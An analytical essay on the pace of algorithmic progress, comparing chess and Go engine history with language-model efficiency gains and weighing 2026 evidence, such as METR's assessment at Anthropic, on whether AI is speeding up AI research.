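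Machine learning is the most instructive case, though it looked like the least promising field in the collection. Grace found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that software for vision and language tended to level off well below human ability. But in October 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team had cut the error rate in an image-recognition contest to 15%, when everyone else was at 25%. Yann LeCun, who had developed the type of network they used, credited a very efficient program for graphics processors, which let the team train the network in about a week on one machine. The gain required both new hardware and new code, although the method itself was old.

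AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated Grace's findings but warned that nobody had updated them since 2013 and that progress in machine learning had sped up. Past progress was therefore the least reliable guide to future progress in machine learning, the field that now matters most to AI forecasters.

### What the Go regression adds

Thompson and colleagues found an R-squared of 0.49 for Go, against 0.88 for chess. This difference does not by itself show that computing power mattered less in Go or that chess is unusual.

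Chess has a higher R-squared than Go largely because its record is longer. Go programs were typically 396 points from the fitted line, but they also improved faster than chess programs, so in both games the typical distance equals just under five years of progress. The chess data cover more than sixty years and the Go data only about thirty, so the same scatter is larger relative to the total improvement in Go.

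Methods in Go changed more abruptly than in chess. Programs improved a great deal after 2006, when programmers began using random sampling to guide the search, and again when DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with neural networks. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one in 2016. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut had said that such a win might take a hundred years. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, so the victory doesn't show what the new methods could have done on older machines.

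### Where chess and language models differ

Chess engines have had the same goal since the 1950s, which is to win games. Language models have to write code, answer questions and prove theorems, among other tasks, and no single result shows whether a model has improved overall. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by fitting a straight line between a model's capability and the logarithm of the computation used to train it. This resembles the simple equation for chess ratings, but the scale has no equivalent of winning a game, and it depends on which benchmarks are included.

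Chess engines and language models also differ in when the computation happens. The fixed-software curves in chess measure what an engine gains from more search during a game, while most estimates for language models measure what they gain from more training, so we can infer little about one from the other. The difference has narrowed since developers began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By one estimate, the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation, though these models use much more computation per answer. Modern chess engines have narrowed the difference too, since they now rely on networks that took a great deal of computation to train.

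The third difference is who does the work. Stockfish's volunteers share their code and test results, and Grace found that individuals, pairs or university groups wrote nearly all the leading Go programs. Large firms build the leading language models. They can raise their spending on researchers and experiments far faster than volunteers, but they keep many results secret, so several firms may pay for the same discovery. The Stockfish estimate of λ, the exponent that describes how much extra research speeds up progress, could therefore be too high for the AI industry as a whole. It could be too low for a single firm whose staff share results internally and have more computers for experiments.

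### Do better algorithms help equally at every scale?

In the best-known estimate for language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of models published since 2012 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the total gain in efficiency at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Over the same period, developers increased the computation they used by about seven orders of magnitude.

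That estimate has the same weakness as the chess regressions, because computation and algorithms improved together. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this would reduce the estimated gain about tenfold. They took a more direct approach by training small models with and without particular improvements and measuring how much computation each one saved.

Most of the savings were modest. Together, all the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. The total rose to about 76 times after adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The earlier estimate was still about 290 times as large.

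Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by the scale of the models. Before 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which processes text in sequence. The Transformer, which replaced it, processes many words at once, and its errors fall faster as training computation grows. Switching to the Transformer therefore saves more computation at larger scales. In their experiments, the switch reduced the computation needed 7.9-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. The reduction would be about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models and 352-fold at the scale of 2023 models.

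The other change that depends on scale is how developers divide computation between a larger network and more training text. Researchers at first recommended too little text, and correcting this reduces the computation needed 3.7-fold at 2023 scale. The remaining improvements counted contribute 2.6-fold at any scale. Including the 352-fold gain from the first change, the total is 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, or about 3,400-fold, close to the published 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

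Neil Thompson, who led the study of computing power in chess, helped produce both this estimate and the one from 2024. The new estimate is still an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the fit starts from training runs about a millionth the size of those in 2023. A small error in the estimated rate at which LSTMs improve with scale would change the figure of 352 considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also could not search for the best settings for large LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

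If the finding is right, software can appear to improve even when nobody discovers anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same modern design every year with 4.1 times as much computation as the year before. The design's efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Both figures are correct, but only the second reflects the lack of new research.

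Christiano also asked whether gains depend on scale for chess programs adapted to bigger computers. The swap experiments did not settle this, so the evidence that gains depend on scale is stronger for language models than for chess.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a simple way to describe gains that depend on scale. If *F* is training computation, its model is

capability = *k* × log *F* + *b*.

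The main analysis assumes that better algorithms raise *b*, which saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. If they raise the slope *k* instead, the proportion saved grows with scale. As a made-up example, suppose capability equals log₁₀ *F* with the old algorithms, and new algorithms increase the slope by 10%. A model trained with 10¹⁶ operations then performs as well as one trained with 10^17.6 operations using the old algorithms, a 40-fold gain. A model trained with 10²² operations performs as well as an old one trained with 10^24.2, a gain of almost 160-fold.

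The comparison between hardware and software also depends on scale. Moore's two-year rule gives a 32-fold gain over ten years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved by a factor of only 20 for models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, which is less than chips did, but by a factor of thousands for the largest models. The comparison of Fritz with Stockfish 8 showed a similar pattern in chess.

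### What scale does to the returns to research

Estimates of *r*, the returns to research, also have this problem. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for AI is higher than the 0.83 for Stockfish, but its interval is so wide that the two are compatible.

Crediting researchers with gains that came from larger training runs makes an estimate of *r* too high. If *r* is estimated by simply dividing growth rates, the error is proportional. Ho and colleagues' halving time implies growth of 2.83-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies 2.1-fold. An *r* of 1.07 based on the first rate would fall to 0.76 with the second. Tadepalli's estimate may not have used either rate, so this shows only how easily the correction could move an estimate across the dividing line of one.

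*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that scale also undermines the usual forecast of what would happen after AI automates research. Forecasters normally multiply the quality of algorithms by the amount of training computation, so a million-fold improvement in algorithms counts as much as a million-fold increase in computation. The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training computation. Once a sudden leap in research reached that limit, AI would improve no further until developers built more computers.

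The truth is probably between the two. Gundlach and colleagues' results are consistent with algorithms continuing to improve when computation is fixed, since a developer with a fixed but very large budget would still have gained hundreds-fold by replacing LSTMs with Transformers. But the results also imply that research is more expensive. If the best ideas show their value only in large training runs, small experiments will miss some of them, and software researchers will depend on computation more than one would guess from counting their working hours. This supports the argument that slow or costly experiments could hold back self-improving machines.

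### Is AI research already speeding up?

By late 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial part of the research at the firms that build them, so forecasters could use direct evidence as well as analogies. The most detailed evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and the use of AI.

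They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Measure | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Pace since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
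| Pace when the data include other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. The 80% figure is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

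In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist offered a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the result of the same change in training, made later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lends this some support, since three of its four measures of capability sped up and reasoning models seemed to be the cause. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers also fits this explanation. METR thinks that causes other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has sustained it since, and most of METR's evidence on that is secret.

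If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training computation. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit a year. If computation still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three to double the total from two to four. Suppose also that labour and computation for experiments matter equally in finding algorithms, so that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress then takes nine times as much labour.

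Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she raises her central guess to about ten because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve. The Stockfish data would suggest a similar or larger number. With a λ of 0.39, tripling the pace of software progress takes about 16 times as much research input, although that input includes both programmers' ideas and computation for testing.

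One would also expect the pace to double at first whether self-improvement eventually speeds up or stalls. Adding a lot of machine labour raises the growth rate at once, and *r* determines what happens afterwards. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns, but one year is too short to show much about *r*. Suppose AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers and the exponents for Stockfish applied, which give an *r* below one. In a year when software efficiency rose between 10-fold and 20-fold, the growth rate would fall by only about a fifth. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is far too wide to detect that. Cotra says a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year, but that extrapolation assumes the acceleration keeps compounding, which is the point in dispute.

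The benchmarks may also overstate how useful the models are for research, which would fit Grace's warning about easily measured qualities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts, extrapolated from benchmarks, of the longest tasks AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times as long as those AI completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. This gap in level doesn't rule out a faster pace of progress, but Naam also found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

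Google DeepMind's account changed during the autumn. In October it reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

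The two statements could both be true, because AI could have become more useful in the weeks between them, or could have helped maintain a pace that would otherwise have slowed. But Kavukcuoglu's statement is weaker evidence of acceleration, because he gave no rate of progress, while the October report described a measured trend.

The two companies' findings bear on Kurzweil and Yudkowsky's dispute over historical trends. Google's steady index resembles Kurzweil's expectation that the old pace would continue as machines took over the work. Anthropic's faster pace fits Yudkowsky's argument that a trend produced by human researchers should change once machines do the research. Google's result is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, because people were still involved in most of the work when the company measured it.
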